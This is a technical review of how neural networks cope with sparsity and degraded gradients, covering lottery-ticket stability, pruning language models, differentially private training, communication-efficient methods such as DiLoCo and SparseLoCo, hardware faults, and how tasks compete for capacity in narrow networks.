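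### Stability and accuracy in sparse networks

Frankle and colleagues then turned to the sparse networks, starting with those whose weights they had rewound to step 0. In some versions they used a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, or a warmup, which starts with small updates and gradually enlarges them.

| Network | Dense accuracy | Sparse accuracy | Shortfall (points) | Sparse network stable? |
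|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 98.3% | 98.2% | 0.1 | yes |
| ResNet-20, standard | 91.7% | 88.5% | 3.2 | no |
| ResNet-20, lower learning rate | 88.8% | 89.0% | −0.2 | yes |
| ResNet-20, warmup | 89.7% | 89.6% | 0.1 | yes |
| VGG-16, standard | 93.7% | 90.9% | 2.8 | no |
| VGG-16, lower learning rate | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.1 | yes |
| VGG-16, warmup | 93.4% | 93.2% | 0.2 | yes |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.7% | 2.4 | no |
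| Inception-v3 | 78.1% | 75.7% | 2.4 | no |

The sparse networks matched their dense counterparts only when they were stable. In the four that did not match them, the chosen connections and starting weights were no better than random ones.

Some of the matches are less impressive than they look. The lower learning rate reduced the dense ResNet-20's accuracy by almost 3 points, so its sparse version could match it at 89.0%. That was only half a point above the standard sparse version that had failed, though with about half as many weights. VGG-16 gives clearer evidence. Warmup lowered its dense accuracy by 0.3 points and raised its sparse accuracy by 2.3, and the sparse network kept 1.5% of the weights both with and without warmup.

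Rewinding to a slightly later step also worked, without changing the learning rate. Frankle and colleagues found that sparse versions of the standard ResNet-20 became stable when rewound to step 500 of 63,000, and sparse versions of VGG-16 when rewound to step 1,000. The ImageNet networks had to be rewound to a point five or six passes through the data. The sparse networks matched the accuracy of the dense ones at nearly the same rewinding points. Their training error also fell, so they had become easier to train as well as better at generalizing.

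Most of these sparse networks became stable earlier than the dense ones. ResNet-50 needed 5 passes through the data when sparse and 18 when dense. If having fewer weights simply made training more sensitive to noise, the sparse networks would have become stable later. A likely explanation is that the mask, which comes from a finished training run, carries information about the basin where that run ended. Equally sparse networks with randomly chosen connections lacked this information, and all except LeNet were unstable and less accurate at every rewinding point Frankle and colleagues tested.

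The same experiments give a rough measure of how many of each network's weights are surplus. ResNet-20 could lose about 20% of its weights at random and still train to full accuracy, while VGG-16 could lose 83%. With the best masks and rewinding, these shares could rise to about 87% and 99%. VGG-16 has 14.7 million weights and ResNet-20 has 274,000, so one would expect VGG-16 to have the larger proportional surplus on the same task. Yet under random pruning VGG-16 still needs 2.5 million weights, nine times ResNet-20's total, so the surplus depends on a network's design as well as its size.

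### Whether dense networks simply have more good solutions

The dense networks were also unstable at the start, but this did not harm them. Different data orders led ResNet-20 to different basins, yet its accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points between starting weights. This fits the idea of alternative solutions. A dense network may have so many good minima that noise only determines which one training reaches, while a mask may rule out most of them.

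A dense layer works equally well with its neurons in any order, but if a mask leaves each neuron with different connections, perhaps only one order works. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* to explain why a winning ticket's mask works badly with new random starting weights. They trained two dense networks from different starting weights and paired the neurons that responded most similarly to the same images. They then rearranged the first network's mask to match the order of the second network's neurons.

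The second network reached higher accuracy with the rearranged mask than with the original on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the advantage grew as the networks became sparser. The resulting networks also differed from one another more than networks that Adnan and colleagues retrained from a single winning ticket. A single mask therefore excludes solutions that a dense network could use. But even the rearranged mask worked poorly with completely random weights and needed weights rewound to an early training step, so a mismatch between mask and basin is only part of the explanation.

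The link between instability and low accuracy does not prove that noise causes the failures. The accuracy of sparse runs varied little, with standard deviations below 0.2 points, less than a tenth of the shortfalls. It should have varied widely if data order led some runs to good minima and others to bad ones. The unstable networks reached different basins that were about equally mediocre. Good sparse solutions did exist, since equally sparse networks reached full accuracy after rewinding to a later step. The failed networks seem to have lacked a usable path from random weights to such a solution.

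Updates that are too large for a sparse network early in training could cause both the instability and the low accuracy. That would explain why warmup, a lower learning rate and later rewinding all improved stability and accuracy. Stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for full accuracy. Dense networks reach full accuracy despite being unstable at the start of training, while randomly pruned LeNets were almost stable but 1.6 points less accurate than the dense network. For ResNet-20, stability and full accuracy appeared at about the same rewinding step only when between 13% and 51% of the weights remained.

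Later work shows that this sensitivity appears even when the data order is the same. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş et al., 2025) trained two copies of a dense ResNet-20 on the same data in the same order, after slightly changing one copy. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to make the copies end up in different basins. The same changes had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training. Reordering the neurons did not put the copies in the same basin, which suggests that they had learned different functions rather than the same function with the neurons in a different order.

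A wider, shallower network with about as many parameters was more stable, and so was a network trained with a warmup ten times longer. The network's shape and the way training begins can therefore affect stability even when the number of parameters stays the same. More training doesn't always improve stability. When Kwok and colleagues adapted the language model BERT to new tasks, the version with the most prior training was the least stable on two of them.

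One could test whether noise harms sparse networks by training the same sparse network with much larger batches at the same learning rate, which would reduce the noise. If accuracy stayed the same, the number of minima that noise can reach would not explain the shortfall.

### Pruning language models during training

Iterative magnitude pruning takes too much computation for large language models because it repeats the whole training run many times. Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, instead pruned models gradually during a single run. They trained models that began with 58 million to 468 million parameters, removed up to 80% of the prunable weights, and varied when pruning started and finished. The best or nearly best schedule used the first 25% of the computation to train the dense model, the next 50% to prune it, and the last 25% to train what remained. Starting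 to prune immediately usually worked less well.

The final loss L depended on the average number of parameters during training, N̄, and the number of training tokens, D:

L = A/N̄^α + B/D^β + E.

Here A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted to the results. The formula is the standard one for dense language models, with the average parameter count in place of the fixed one. Across 30 combinations of size, sparsity and training length, its predictions differed from the actual loss by 0.016 on average. The largest errors, averaging 0.03, came at 60% sparsity.

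Suppose a schedule removes 80% of a model's weights and has 100 units of computation, enough to train the full model for 100 steps. The dense phase uses 25 units for 25 steps. The pruning phase uses about 50 units for about 100 steps, since the model averages roughly half its original size. The last phase uses the remaining 25 units for 125 steps, since each step uses a fifth as much computation as a dense step. Over these 250 steps, the model has on average 40% of its original weights. It should therefore reach the same loss as a dense model of that size trained on as many tokens, while ending with half as many weights.

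Weights that are later removed thus still contribute to what the model learns. In a larger test, Jin and colleagues started with 1.14 billion parameters and removed half. The pruned model's final score was 2.44, compared with 2.46 for a dense model whose size matched the pruned model's average during training. (The paper labels these figures perplexity, but they look like losses.) Average accuracy on five tests was also nearly identical, at 42.42% and 42.45%, but this is weaker evidence of equal ability because both models scored close to chance on two of the tests.

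### Language models that start sparse

If the number of nonzero weights stays constant, the average equals that number, and the formula predicts that a model that is sparse throughout training will do as well as a smaller dense model with the same number of nonzero weights. However, Jin and colleagues fitted the formula only to models that began dense, and newer results suggest that sparse models can do better than the formula predicts.

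*When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 500 training runs with dynamic sparse training, which keeps the number of nonzero weights fixed but changes their positions. At regular intervals, the method removes the smallest weights and activates the same number elsewhere at random. At 75% sparsity, a model's 60 million nonzero weights can thus occupy any of 240 million positions. With the number of nonzero weights held constant, moderate sparsity lowered the loss, but at extreme sparsity the gains leveled off or slightly reversed.

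Sparsity also made repeated training data more useful. If a model sees the same data R more times after the first pass, Wu and colleagues estimate its value in passes through fresh data as

1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)).

The constant R* was 4.4 for dense models and about 6.9 at 50% sparsity. Sixteen passes through the same data thus help a dense model about as much as 5.3 passes' worth of new data, and a half-sparse model about as much as 7.1. Spare positions may help by allowing different sets of connections to be tried during training. But sparsity can also limit memorization, much as weight decay does, and the fitted formula cannot separate these explanations. The estimate that about 50% sparsity gives the lowest loss relies partly on extrapolation, because Wu and colleagues trained on at most 2.6 billion distinct tokens and applied the formula to as many as 130 billion.

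Sparse language models can also look more brittle than they are. In *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, an overlapping team, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), found that the loss jumped whenever dynamic sparse training activated new weights. Removing weights without activating others caused no jumps. The jumps came from Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based.

For a newly activated weight, Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square both start at zero. After one gradient g, the averages are 0.1g and 0.001g², so Adam moves the weight by 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2 times the learning rate, however small g is. Established weights typically move by less than the learning rate. Adam has a correction for this at the start of training, but the correction has faded by the time new weights appear. Xiao and colleagues restarted it for each new weight and briefly reduced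 that weight's learning rate. They also raised the overall learning rate for sparser models. The following perplexities are for a model with 350 million parameters before sparsification, where lower is better:

| Method | 50% of weights active | 20% active | 10% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random connections | 22.90 | 25.40 | 27.44 |
| Changing connections, ordinary Adam | 24.71 | 27.87 | 28.96 |
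| Changing connections, warmup for new weights | 22.52 | 25.59 | 27.67 |
| Changing connections, warmup and higher learning rate | 21.61 | 23.93 | 25.85 |

Changing the connections made the model worse until Xiao and colleagues adjusted the optimizer. With warmup alone, it only matched the model with fixed connections. It clearly outperformed that model with a higher learning rate, but they apparently did not use the higher rate for the model with fixed connections, so these results do not show that changing connections is better in itself.

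For a model with about 1 billion parameters, the complete method reached a perplexity of 15.61, compared with 15.56 for a dense model in an earlier paper. Larger models lost less performance at a given level of sparsity, as expected if they had more redundant parameters. These results also support the suspicion about the image classifiers, that a training recipe designed for dense networks can make sparse ones seem unable to learn.

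### Harder tasks

Most early evidence for pruning came from image classification. *Sparsity May Cry* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argued that such tasks were too easy, and tested pruning on commonsense questions, arithmetic problems, translation between several languages and predicting the heat stability of proteins. Standard methods did worse as the tasks became harder, and some failed after removing only 5% of the weights. Methods that pruned before training generalized especially badly. However, most of the models were pretrained, so the experiments mainly tested how well pruned models adapt rather than how well they learn from random weights. A more careful pruning method also reduced the failures.

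Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) found in *Junk DNA Hypothesis* that removing small weights from language models did more damage on harder tasks and that further training could not fully repair it. For one of their measures of difficulty, part of the extra damage comes from the way it is calculated. They made multiple-choice questions harder by increasing the options from two to four, and measured the loss as a share of the original score. A model that falls from 80% accuracy to random guessing loses 37.5% of its score with two options but 69% with four. Their other measures, such as how much helpful text the model receives, do not have this flaw.

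*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that removing 70% of the weights from Qwen3-8B-Base after training lowered its accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 87.6% to 28.1%, while factual recall declined more gradually. In one example, the pruned model still wrote well-formed arithmetic but left out a step. The pruned model had no further training, so the result does not show what an equally sparse model could learn if trained from the start.

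*Are Sparse Neural Networks Better Hard Sample Learners?* (2024) reports that sparsity can help image classifiers learn from hard or corrupted pictures. Its experiments include networks with 80% of their weights removed, trained on 30% of the usual data. With so little data, limiting memorization may help more than extra capacity. A hard picture also requires only one label, whereas a word problem can require several correct steps.

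The main gap in the evidence on language models that start sparse is that Wu and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues judge success mostly by loss or perplexity. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that adding experts while keeping the number used per token constant continued to lower pretraining loss but, beyond a certain point, worsened mathematical reasoning. Leaving experts idle is different from setting individual weights to zero, so the same may not happen in Wu's and Xiao's models. Still, a sparse model with nearly the same perplexity as a dense one could be noticeably worse at reasoning.

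## Training language models with noisy or incomplete gradients

Some methods keep every weight but degrade the gradient that trains them, which tests Xu's claim more directly than pruning does. If extra parameters protect training, the same damage to the gradient should harm a large language model less than a small one. Engineers damage gradients on purpose to protect the privacy of training data or to reduce communication between computers, and faulty hardware can also damage them. The results are hard to interpret mainly because larger models usually also get more data, larger batches and longer training.

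### Noise added for privacy

Differentially private training limits how much any one example can affect the finished model. At each step, the training program computes a separate gradient for every example and clips it, meaning that it shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. It then averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise drawn from a bell curve. With a limit of 1, the altered gradient is

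g̃ = (1/B) × Σ clip(gᵢ) + (σ/B) × z.

Here B is the batch size, gᵢ is the gradient for example i, σ is the noise multiplier, and z contains an independent random number of variance 1 for each parameter. A smaller privacy budget, ε, gives a stricter guarantee. At ε = 2, adding or removing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e², or about 7.4, apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions.

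The noise on each parameter has a typical size of σ/B, called the noise-batch ratio. For a model with M parameters, the total length of the noise is about √M × σ/B. Suppose that σ is 1 and the average clipped gradient has a length of 0.1:

| Parameters | Batch size | Length of noise | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
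| 100 million | 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 |

The settings in the second and third rows require about the same computation per step, but the larger model's ratio is 1,000 times as high. In practice, larger batches help less than this comparison implies, because they use each example more often and so need a larger σ for the same privacy. According to *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026), when σ is large and training makes many passes through the data, the noise falls only as 1/√B. In the paper's language models, which had about 30 million parameters, the privacy noise was 26 to 192 times as large as an upper bound on the ordinary batch noise.

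### Private models at equal noise and at equal compute

In the linear model discussed earlier, noise of a fixed size per weight did the same total harm however many weights there were, so a high noise-to-signal ratio doesn't necessarily mean that noise harms a large model more.

Language models come close to this pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained versions of BERT with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, both without noise and at 18 noise-batch ratios. They used batches of 1,024 examples in every run and compared the models after equal numbers of steps. At each ratio, models of different sizes also had the same noise per parameter, which makes this the best available test of the effect of size alone.

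In McKenna and colleagues' better-fitting formula for the loss, the penalty for noise is proportional to M^0.07. From the smallest model to the largest, the total length of the noise grows 13-fold, but the penalty grows by only about 43%. Larger models therefore did not tolerate this noise better, and may have tolerated it slightly worse. The exponent is too small to be strong evidence of a difference, since the researchers chose the formula's treatment of noise partly because it matched the shape of their data.

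For the same amount of computation, the best private model is much smaller than the best ordinary one. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the estimated best size is about 100 million parameters with privacy and 10 billion without. Computation is proportional to the number of parameters, the batch size, the length of each example and the number of steps, so a smaller model leaves more computation for large batches, which reduce the noise. This result is mainly about how best to use computation, and does not show that large models are inherently fragile.

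Even with plentiful computation, making a private model larger eventually stops helping. With 10 million people each contributing one text sequence, at ε = 4, computation beyond about 4 × 10²⁰ operations brings little improvement, and the best model at that point has 49 million parameters. With 100 million people, that point moves to about 4 × 10²² operations and 330 million parameters. These limits suggest that spare capacity does not absorb the noise, since a larger model should otherwise have been able to exceed them.

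The estimates for large batches are calculations, because the main experiments used only one batch size. McKenna and colleagues assumed that batch size affects results almost entirely through the noise-batch ratio, but a check with the smallest model contradicted this. At the same ratio, batches of 128 gave a final training loss of 3.59, while batches of 8,192 gave 4.06. They could not explain the difference. A model with 335 million parameters showed the same effect only at the highest of three noise levels.

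### A private model with a billion parameters

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes Google's test of a revised version of these scaling laws on a larger model. The model has 1 billion parameters and a privacy budget of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. It trained for 100,000 steps with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences, for a total of roughly 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats. That is about 53,000 tokens per parameter, compared with a common guideline of 20 for ordinary models. With a noise multiplier of 0.614 and batches this large, the noise had a total length of about 0.04. A batch of 1,000 would have made it about 19.

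The scaling law predicted the final loss to within 1%. The cost of privacy varied between tests:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not stated |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Factual recall (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Factual recall suffered most, possibly because a rare fact appears in only a few examples and private training limits how much a model can learn from each one. Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe, so privacy does not account for the whole gap. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) later measured how much of each model's writing was factually correct. On topics in AI, VaultGemma averaged 43%, compared with 52% for Gemma 3 and 28% for GPT-2.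 VaultGemma shows that private training works at a billion parameters with enormous batches, but one model is not enough to determine whether size made the noise less harmful.

### Sending only the largest entries

When many computers, or workers, train one model together, they normally exchange complete gradients at every step. For a large model, this can take longer than the calculations. Top-k selection reduces the traffic by sending only the k largest entries, and error feedback saves the rest for later:

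1. Each worker adds its new gradient to a buffer that holds everything it has not yet sent.
2. It sends the k entries of the buffer that are furthest from zero.
3. It subtracts what it sent and keeps the remainder.
4. The system averages the workers' messages and updates the weights.

Suppose a worker's gradient is always (10, 3) and it can send only one entry per step. For the first three steps it sends the first entry, while the second builds up in the buffer to 3, 6 and then 9. On the fourth step the second entry reaches 12, which is larger than 10, so the worker sends it and keeps the first entry in the buffer. On the fifth step the first entry reaches 20, and the worker sends that. After five steps, the worker has sent totals of 50 and 12 out of 50 and 15, with the missing 3 still in the buffer. Without feedback, it would have sent 50 and 0.

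Feedback therefore delays most of the information, whereas the parts of the gradient that Xu deleted were lost. *The Convergence of Sparsified Gradient Methods* (2018) uses this in a proof by bounding how far the weights can stray from those that complete updates would have produced. However, some of the delayed information is out of date when it arrives, and it arrives as one step of 12 instead of four steps of 3. *Regularized Top-k* (2025) compares these larger steps to raising the learning rate, which often speeds up training but can prevent it from converging if the increase is too large.

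*Rethinking gradient sparsification as total error minimization* (2021) measures the benefit of feedback in an image classifier, ResNet-18, using a method that sends every entry above a threshold. With feedback, the network reached its normal accuracy while sending 0.12% of the entries on average. Without feedback, it fell short of that accuracy even when sending 5%. The network was the same size in both cases, so its ability to learn from so few entries depended on how the method handled the unsent ones.

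### Synchronizing rarely

DiLoCo reduces communication by exchanging updates less often. Several copies of the model, called replicas, each train on different data, typically for 30 steps. DiLoCo then averages the changes in their weights and treats the average as a gradient for one outer step. This step uses momentum, which carries part of the previous outer steps forward. Every replica then continues from the updated weights.

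Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, compared DiLoCo with ordinary training across a wide range of sizes. The table gives the ordinary loss and the amount that DiLoCo added to it:

| Parameters | Ordinary loss | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.003 | +0.023 | +0.069 | +0.136 |
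| 180 million | 2.950 | −0.007 | +0.007 | +0.031 | +0.069 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.008 | +0.004 | +0.020 | +0.045 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.009 | −0.003 | +0.006 | +0.025 |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.005 | −0.004 | +0.006 | not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.004 | −0.004 | +0.006 | not tested |

With eight replicas, the penalty fell by about four fifths as models grew from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, which is the strongest evidence here that larger models cope better with incomplete updates. With four replicas, the penalty stopped shrinking at 2.4 billion parameters. Imperfect training settings may be part of the reason, because Charles and colleagues predicted the settings for the two largest models instead of tuning them.

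With one replica, DiLoCo has nothing to synchronize, but its outer momentum still helped it beat ordinary training at every model size. Comparing four replicas with one separates this benefit from the effect of splitting the work. Using four replicas raised the loss by 0.072 at 35 million parameters, 0.015 at 2.4 billion and 0.010 at 10 billion, so the gap kept shrinking, though slowly.

Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models also saw more data. The 2.4-billion-parameter model trained on 27 times as many tokens as the 90-million-parameter model, but its best batch size, according to the fitted formula for four replicas, was only about five times as large. It therefore went through about five times as many steps and synchronizations. Its smaller penalty could come from the longer training, the extra parameters or both.

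A 2026 successor provides a test of training length alone. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a system in which replicas no longer wait for each other, and a central program combines whichever updates have arrived. For a model with 2 billion parameters and eight replicas, the average scores on text tests were:

| Training tokens | Ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo |
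|---|---|---|
| 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 |
| 260 billion | 61.8 | 62.1 |
| 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 |

Longer training apparently closed the gap without adding parameters. But the differences are small, and at 26 billion tokens the average ranged from 54.4 to 55.9 with no steady trend as the number of replicas changed. The system also roughly matched ordinary training at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, where the token budget again grew with model size.

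The Google team then simulated hardware failures while training a model with 5 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. They assumed 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so a chip failed about every 26 seconds. The model's average text score was 69.8 both with and without the failures. These failures remove some updates and leave recovering replicas with outdated weights, but they don't put false values into the gradient.

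The optimizer can matter as much as model size. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) traces the harm from adding replicas at a fixed token budget to each replica's small batch and the way its optimizer processes the resulting gradients. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), which used eight replicas to train a model with 178 million parameters, replacing AdamW with the Muon optimizer lowered the loss by more than about 2% at equal compute, as did changing how the outer step combined the updates. In the experiments by Charles and colleagues, increasing model size 13-fold, from 180 million to 2.4 billion parameters, reduced the eight-replica penalty by only 1.2 percentage points.

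### Combining the two methods

SparseLoCo synchronizes workers rarely and sends only the largest entries of each update. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a model with 512 million parameters and eight workers, which synchronized every 15 steps. Each worker sent about 3% of the entries, rounding each to one of four values (2 bits). The model reached a loss of 2.70, compared with 2.69 for ordinary training and 2.76 for DiLoCo, which sent every entry. Judging by message size and count, SparseLoCo sent about 900 times less data than ordinary training.

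SparseLoCo can do better than DiLoCo while sending less because its buffer of unsent values also acts as momentum. Without outer momentum, DiLoCo's loss rose to 2.87. If SparseLoCo sent everything, its buffer would be almost empty and it would also lose the benefit of momentum. Sarfi and colleagues multiplied the buffer's contents by 0.95 at each synchronization, so only about 36% of an unsent value remains after 20 synchronizations.

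The choice of what to discard mattered a great deal. Sending the same share of entries, but choosing them at random, gave a loss of 2.98, and rounding to 1 bit instead of 2 raised the loss to 4.79. Decoupled DiLoCo, which apparently has no buffer for rounding errors, was almost unharmed by rounding to 4 bits, but its loss rose by 32% at 2 bits. A model can thus be almost unaffected by one kind of information loss and still fail when that loss is slightly greater.

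The results for two model sizes show no general tendency for larger models to lose less. The next table gives the increase in loss over ordinary training, using the best share of entries for SparseLoCo in each case:

| Workers | Steps between synchronizations | SparseLoCo, 178M | SparseLoCo, 512M | DiLoCo, 178M | DiLoCo, 512M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 32 | 15 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
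| 8 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 100 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

DiLoCo's penalty shrank in three of the four cases, while SparseLoCo's never did. Between 512 million and 2 billion parameters, however, both penalties fell sharply. With 16 workers, 50 steps between synchronizations and 6.25% of the entries sent, SparseLoCo's fell from 0.13 to 0.02 and DiLoCo's from 0.18 to 0.03. The larger model also trained on about four times as many tokens, so these experiments, like those by Charles and colleagues, don't separate the effect of model size from that of additional training data.

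*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet with SparseLoCo. The model scored 61.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on twice as many tokens. The run shows that SparseLoCo can work at this size. Nobody has trained the same model on the same data with complete gradients, so the loss in performance from using incomplete gradients is unknown.

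### Errors from faulty hardware

A defective chip can produce a wrong result without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) traces these errors to causes such as hidden defects in the silicon, aging circuits and reduced voltage. Typically, one or more bits in a stored number flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

The harm from a flipped bit in a gradient depends on which bit flips. Many language models use a 16-bit format in which some bits store a number's digits and others store its scale. Flipping the last digit bit changes a value by less than 1%, but flipping the top scale bit turns 0.01 into about 3 × 10³⁶, an error too large for spare parameters to average out. If the training program then shrinks the whole gradient to a standard length, the false entry takes up nearly all of that length and every correct entry becomes practically zero.

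Most real errors seem to be much milder. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) examines training on faulty machines that a company had removed from service, and reports that the errors changed the gradient within one step by only a small amount relative to its size. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), Altenbernd and Wiesner injected faults while training models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults caused short jumps in the loss, some changed the weights lastingly, and others produced invalid numbers that spread through the calculation. Detecting suspicious updates and repeating the latest step largely repaired the damage. They do not report that larger models withstood the faults better.

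Larger models may also face more of these errors. *TrainSDC* (2026) points out that they usually need more chips and longer runs, which raises the chance that a fault will affect training. If a larger model needs ten times as many chips for three times as long, and the fault rate per chip stays the same, it will encounter about 30 times as many faults. Each fault would then have to do less than a thirtieth as much damage for the total damage to be smaller.

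## Adding tasks while model size stays fixed

Many of the experiments with damaged gradients gave larger models more data as well as more parameters, so it is hard to tell what the parameters contributed. We can test more directly whether tasks use up a network's surplus by holding its size fixed and increasing its task load, meaning the number, difficulty or rarity of the tasks it must learn. This test needs no added noise, because each task's updates already disturb parameters that other tasks use. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) work out how tasks should compete in a simple network, then look for this competition in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters.

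### Which features a narrow network keeps

The simple network learns a mixture of regression tasks, and each task is to predict a list of numbers from the input. A task's answers depend on several features, which are directions in the input. A feature's strength is how much of the variation in the answers it accounts for. No two tasks share a feature. A shared layer of N neurons reduces the input to N numbers, and a separate output layer for each task turns those numbers into answers. The network also receives a label that identifies the task, so the tasks compete only for the shared layer.

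If the output layers are as good as possible, the error on a task equals the total strength of the features that the shared layer leaves out. The overall loss weights each task's error by how often the task appears. Leaving out a feature therefore raises the loss by the feature's utility:

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature.

Huang and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the shared layer captures the N features with the highest utilities, whichever tasks they belong to. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the examples and a rare task makes up 5%. Each has five features, with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. The ranking begins as follows:

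| Rank | Feature | Frequency × strength | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.95 × 1 | 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.95 × 1/4 | 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.95 × 1/9 | 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.95 × 1/16 | 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.05 × 1 | 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth | 0.95 × 1/25 | 0.038 |
| 7 | Rare task, second | 0.05 × 1/4 | 0.013 |

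A network of width 4 uses its whole shared layer for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one, though it could capture 97% of the rare task's signal if it trained on that task alone. With a fifth neuron, the network also learns the rare task's first feature, which carries 68% of the signal. Changing the data can have the same effect. If the rare task made up 6% of the examples instead of 5%, its first feature would rank fourth, and the network of width 4 would learn it.

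In the linear model discussed earlier, adding constraints did not make any one constraint more fragile, because the model had room for all of them. Here the two tasks have ten features in total, so any network with a width below ten must leave some out. Accuracy also drops very unevenly across tasks. A rare task can fail completely while common tasks remain accurate, barely changing the average loss.

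More data does not bring back the missing features, because the rule describes the best solution that a network of a given width can reach with unlimited data. Huang and colleagues argue that language models face a similar limit. In the standard formula for a language model's loss, which Jin and colleagues adapted for pruning, unlimited data removes the data term, B/D^β, but leaves A/N^α, where N is now the number of parameters. Only extra parameters can reduce that term. With the exponents they use, 0.46 for parameters and 0.51 for data, the two terms are nearly equal when training makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. A smaller model with unlimited data could then match a larger one only if it had at least about a quarter as many parameters. This assumes that the formula holds for extremely long training, and they acknowledge that it may not.

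### Why a narrow network forgets rare examples

Between two examples of a rare task, a network may go through hundreds of updates for common tasks. To find out when these updates are harmful, Huang and colleagues prove a limit on the length of the common tasks' gradient in the shared layer:

length of gradient ≤ 2√(u₁ × δ).

u₁ is the highest utility of any common feature, and δ is the total utility of the common features that the layer has not yet captured. In the example above, u₁ is 0.95. When the layer has captured only the first common feature, δ is 0.44 and the limit is 1.29. The limit falls to 0.38 after four features and to zero after all five. Once a network has learned its common tasks completely, their gradients no longer move the shared layer, and any spare neurons can learn something else.

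A large δ permits a strong gradient but does not guarantee one. If a narrow network has settled on the best features for the common tasks, their gradient is zero even though the network lacks room for the rest. Interference begins when a rare example pushes the layer away from those features. Suppose the push turns one neuron through an angle θ, away from a common feature of utility μ and toward a rare feature of utility u. The loss changes by

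(μ − u) × sin²θ.

At width 4, the weakest common feature in use has a utility of 0.059, compared with 0.050 for the rare feature. Turning a neuron toward the rare feature raises the loss, so later updates turn it back. At width 5, if a network started with all five common features, the weakest would have a utility of only 0.038. Turning toward the rare feature would lower the loss, so the neuron would keep turning until it had switched.

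A network with a single neuron forgets a rare task quickly. If a rare example turns the neuron slightly away from the common task, each later update for the common task multiplies the angle by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, 82% of the angle remains after 10 common updates, 13% after 100 and 0.004% after 500. The network then has to learn the rare task almost from scratch when the next rare example arrives. Huang and colleagues call this an update-and-forget loop. In their simulation, the two tasks made up 90% and 10% of the examples. The common task dominated the single neuron, but when they added a second neuron, each neuron specialized in one task.

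### Tests on synthetic tasks

The utility rule closely predicted the error on each task for networks of various widths trained on 32 tasks, whose frequencies fell steadily from the most common to the rarest. In a simplified version with one feature per task, the rule predicts that a network needs k neurons to learn the kth most common task, and the results matched almost exactly. When the tasks also differed in complexity, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility did. Some features of a rare task had higher utilities than the weaker features of more common tasks, and networks learned these rare-task features at smaller widths.

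The standard runs lasted 100,000 steps. Extending them to a million made no difference on the tasks that did not fit. Errors on those tasks stayed close to what a network would get by always giving the average answer, so slow learning alone does not explain why the narrow networks failed on them.

A separate experiment tested whether networks forget between rare examples. Huang and colleagues withheld the rarest task for a set number of steps, then supplied all the missing examples in one batch to keep its overall frequency the same. For a task that makes up 0.06% of the examples, this means about 20 examples every 64 steps or about 400 every 1,280 steps. Narrow networks briefly learned something from each batch but lost it before the next, while wider networks kept enough to build on. With longer gaps, networks of every width had learned less of the rare task by the end of training, but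 the drop was much steeper in narrow networks. The common tasks were hardly affected.

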